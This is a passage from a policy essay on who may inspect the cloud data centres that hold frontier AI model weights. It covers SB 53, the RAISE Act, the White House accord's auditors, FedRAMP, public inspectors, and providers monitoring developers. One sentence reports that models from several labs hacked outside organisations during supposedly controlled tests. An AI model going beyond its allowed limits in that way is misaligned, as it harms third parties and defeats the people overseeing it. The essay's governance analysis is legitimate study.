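The objection is that this puts the duty on the customer when the host controls the building. Banks faced the same problem, and hyperscalers gave in partly because every bank in Europe needed the same terms. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and some of them are hyperscalers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025 as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not commit them to open their data centres to Anthropic. However, a few AI developers spend so much on computing that turning them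 all away would be costly for a host.

### California and New York

California is one of two American states with laws that specifically mention model weights. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its precautions.

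The legislature's stated intent for SB 53 was "to create more transparency" (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025), and the law does not set a security standard. A developer could comply by accurately describing modest precautions, and may omit details that would help an attacker.

The law is more useful if a developer promises more. If the developer commits in its framework to inspecting every host once a year and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with a $10 billion computing contract, but the developer would also have to explain the failure to investors and customers. A host would also find a published, enforceable framework harder to dismiss in negotiations than a voluntary policy.

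New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same duty concerning unreleased weights. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can enforce some of the obligations and that developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

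Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's amended Act on frontier AI developers gives "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" to the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017, the department's cybersecurity rule has required financial companies to set minimum security practices for their suppliers, assess those suppliers periodically and address security in contracts, so its staff already know how to regulate a supplier through its customer.

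The department could therefore try to write a similar rule for AI developers and their hosts. It has not proposed one. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, because a duty to describe security practices is narrower than a duty to obtain particular contract terms.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should let agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. A federal agency with that power could set terms for hosting contracts across the country, although the paper is not about cloud hosts. A common problem with standards is that they can take years to write, and AI hardware changes faster. An agency could partly avoid this problem by specifying who must have access and leaving the technical tests to the auditor.

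### The White House Accord's auditors

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and give the auditors' reports to a board committee (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

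The AI labs have pledged to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord gives auditors no rights against hosts. A firm that OpenAI hires to audit it can't enter CoreWeave's buildings unless OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave allows it. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Those two companies account for $154.9 billion (56%) of the $276.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to the three hyperscalers.

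If the new AI auditors cannot examine the machines holding the weights, they could still report this to the board committee. They could also qualify their opinion or decline to give one, as accountants must when they cannot see enough evidence about a company's finances. No published part of the accord requires this, but the companies could include it in the standards due in January. The requirement would be a small burden and would give their negotiators a reason to ask hosts for access.

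Nobody is required to enforce the principles. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that break them, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". But Barbry also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

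Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, raised another problem in *Fortune*. She calls the accord's treatment of independent assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit from stricter rules on who may do this work. But the question is a good one, because companies that can choose both their auditor and the standard may face very little scrutiny.

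### Public inspectors

A government could remove the need for bargaining by sending its own inspectors to cloud providers that host frontier model weights. Heim and colleagues come closest to proposing this. They argue that because preventing theft is a public good, governments could make security measures for AI compulsory, as they already do for data centres that handle American health and defence data.

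They also suggest spot checks and investigations of computing providers, and perhaps licences like those for operators of other critical infrastructure. A regulator could then withdraw the licence of a host that failed to protect model weights. They present this as a conceptual model that needs more research, and do not specify what an inspector would examine in the server room.

Public authorities in Europe already have some of these powers. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, lets national authorities carry out on-site inspections and random checks at large cloud and data-centre companies, and order security audits. They oversee the provider's security as a whole, so in principle their checks could include a cluster that holds frontier model weights. But they have many other companies to supervise, and several countries were late putting the directive into national law.

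FedRAMP, the US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, offers a different model, in which many customers share one assessment. It began in 2011, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in 2022. In its traditional form it works like this:

1. A cloud provider that wants to sell to federal agencies documents its controls against a list drawn from NIST's general catalogue. The list is longer for more sensitive data.
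2. An accredited outside firm tests the controls. The provider normally pays for this.
3. A federal agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the service.
4. Other agencies can reuse the evidence instead of commissioning their own tests.
5. The provider reports regularly on vulnerabilities, and the outside firm tests a selection of controls again each year.

An AI version could use a standard written for model weights, such as RAND's for SL3, though this is again an extrapolation. Small developers would benefit most, because they could see the same result as OpenAI without negotiating for it. Accreditation would also partly answer Desai's question.

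The government's leverage under FedRAMP comes from its spending. A provider that fails the assessment cannot sell the service to federal agencies, but may still host model weights for other customers. A new cloud company with one huge AI customer and no federal business could ignore the programme. Heim and colleagues mention that many providers voluntarily use FedRAMP-accredited firms to check that they comply with American arms-export rules, which have no formal certification for clouds. Those providers are already legally required to follow the export rules, and hosts of model weights would need a legal duty too.

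A public inspectorate would collect descriptions of how to break into the world's most valuable data centres, which would make it a target for foreign spies. Its own government might also misuse the access, and Heim and colleagues warn that the strategic value of AI would give states strong incentives to do so. They suggest confidential computing as a partial defence, because it prevents a provider from reading data that it could otherwise hand over.

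The small number of sites helps, and a government worried about foreign spies already has vetted staff and secure buildings, which a commercial audit firm may lack. But like the ESAs, the government would have to compete with the industry for people who understand the hardware.

### Should the law help?

The argument for a statutory right starts with the fact that a developer would not bear most of the harm if somebody stole its model and used it to attack hospitals or help make a biological weapon. The developer does have a good reason to prevent theft, because it would lose sales.

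To use invented numbers, suppose a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion. Suppose also that a thorough inspection programme would cost $300 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. The programme would save the developer an average of $200 million a year, so a company that considered only its own interests would not pay for it. But it would save the world, including the developer, an average of $1 billion a year, more than three times its cost.

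Competition between developers makes this worse, because a developer that insists on an inspection clause may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Both might prefer a rule that made every developer insist on one. A law can impose such a rule, whereas developers could breach competition law by agreeing on one themselves.

The best argument against giving AI developers a statutory right is that they hardly need one. DORA's drafters worried about financial firms that could not get providers to accept audit clauses, but a rich AI developer can buy a great deal of access. If it spends the money on faster chips instead, legislators should hesitate to assume that they understand the developer's risks better than it does.

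This argument is persuasive about the developer's own losses but weak on everyone else's. A wealthy developer can bargain for security, but its wealth gives it no reason to bargain on behalf of strangers. The argument also doesn't cover a small developer with a dangerous biology model, because that developer can't bargain at all.

A more serious worry is that official approval can falsely reassure customers, so that they stop asking questions. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had been selling FedRAMP-authorised cloud services to the government for years.

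In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. American "escorts" supervised the engineers but often lacked the skills to tell what they were doing. Microsoft stopped the practice within days of the report. These systems were among the most heavily assessed commercial computing in the world, because the Defense Department has its own authorisation process on top of FedRAMP.

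These cases suggest that a law should not treat a passed inspection as proof of safety. It could require auditors to list what they did not examine, and keep the developer liable for a theft even after a clean report. The cases don't show that inspection is useless, since nobody knows how many weaknesses the same assessments removed. A determined auditor could have discovered the escorts, for example, by watching a few maintenance sessions.

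On balance, there is a good case for a narrow legal requirement. A developer whose model could do serious harm if stolen should not be allowed to keep the weights at a host that no independent expert may inspect. The requirement should depend on how dangerous the model is, because the developer's size and number of customers are poor guides to that. The case for copying the banks' "unrestricted" access is much weaker, since too many visitors would endanger the weights.

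### Should cloud providers check the developers?

Most of *Governing Through the Cloud* concerns how cloud providers could scrutinize AI developers, rather than the reverse. Heim and colleagues observed that governments were starting to regulate frontier AI but relied largely on developers to report on themselves. A few computing providers serve most of these developers and can see things that a regulator can't. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to act as intermediaries, much as banks check their customers' identities and report suspected money laundering.

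One proposal would give cloud providers four jobs: securing the infrastructure, recording how much computing each large customer uses, verifying certain facts about that use, and cutting off customers that break the rules. Providers already collect most of the basic data for billing and maintenance.

A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time the customer has them and the share of their capacity in use. It can also use electricity consumption and traffic between machines to help judge whether the customer is training a model or answering users' questions. The provider does not need to read the customer's code for either.

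A cloud provider would need much more information to check which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to read customers' code and data for this purpose. They hope that confidential computing will let a developer prove one fact, such as a test result, without revealing anything else, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated such methods in practice.

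A developer could also split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Anthropic already has at least six hosts for ordinary business reasons, so using several would not by itself indicate a split run. To detect one, providers would have to share information about their customers, which could reveal a great deal about a customer's plans to its competitors.

The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under which the Commerce Department drafted rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The idea could now also help detect attacks by AI models. AFP reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all admitted that their models hacked outside organisations during tests that were supposed to be controlled. A host that monitored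 outgoing traffic might notice such an attack before the developer did.

A cloud provider may be a poor judge of its own customers. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in such cases, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on the partnerships. A provider that competes with a developer has an incentive to judge it too harshly. For example, if SpaceX, which owns Grok, could suspend Anthropic's training over a suspected violation, Anthropic would want someone else to decide whether the suspicion was justified.

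Later work relies less on the provider's honesty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker, Heim and others, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Much of this technology still has to be built or tested against serious attackers.

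A cloud provider's monitoring of its customers can conflict with checks on the provider itself. Each monitoring tool that a provider attaches to a customer's machines is another route an attacker might use to reach the model weights. Measuring a building's electricity use from outside the servers adds little risk, but software with administrator access to each machine adds a lot. Heim and colleagues accept that providers with these powers would need oversight, so a government that adopted their plan would probably have to send inspectors to the providers anyway.
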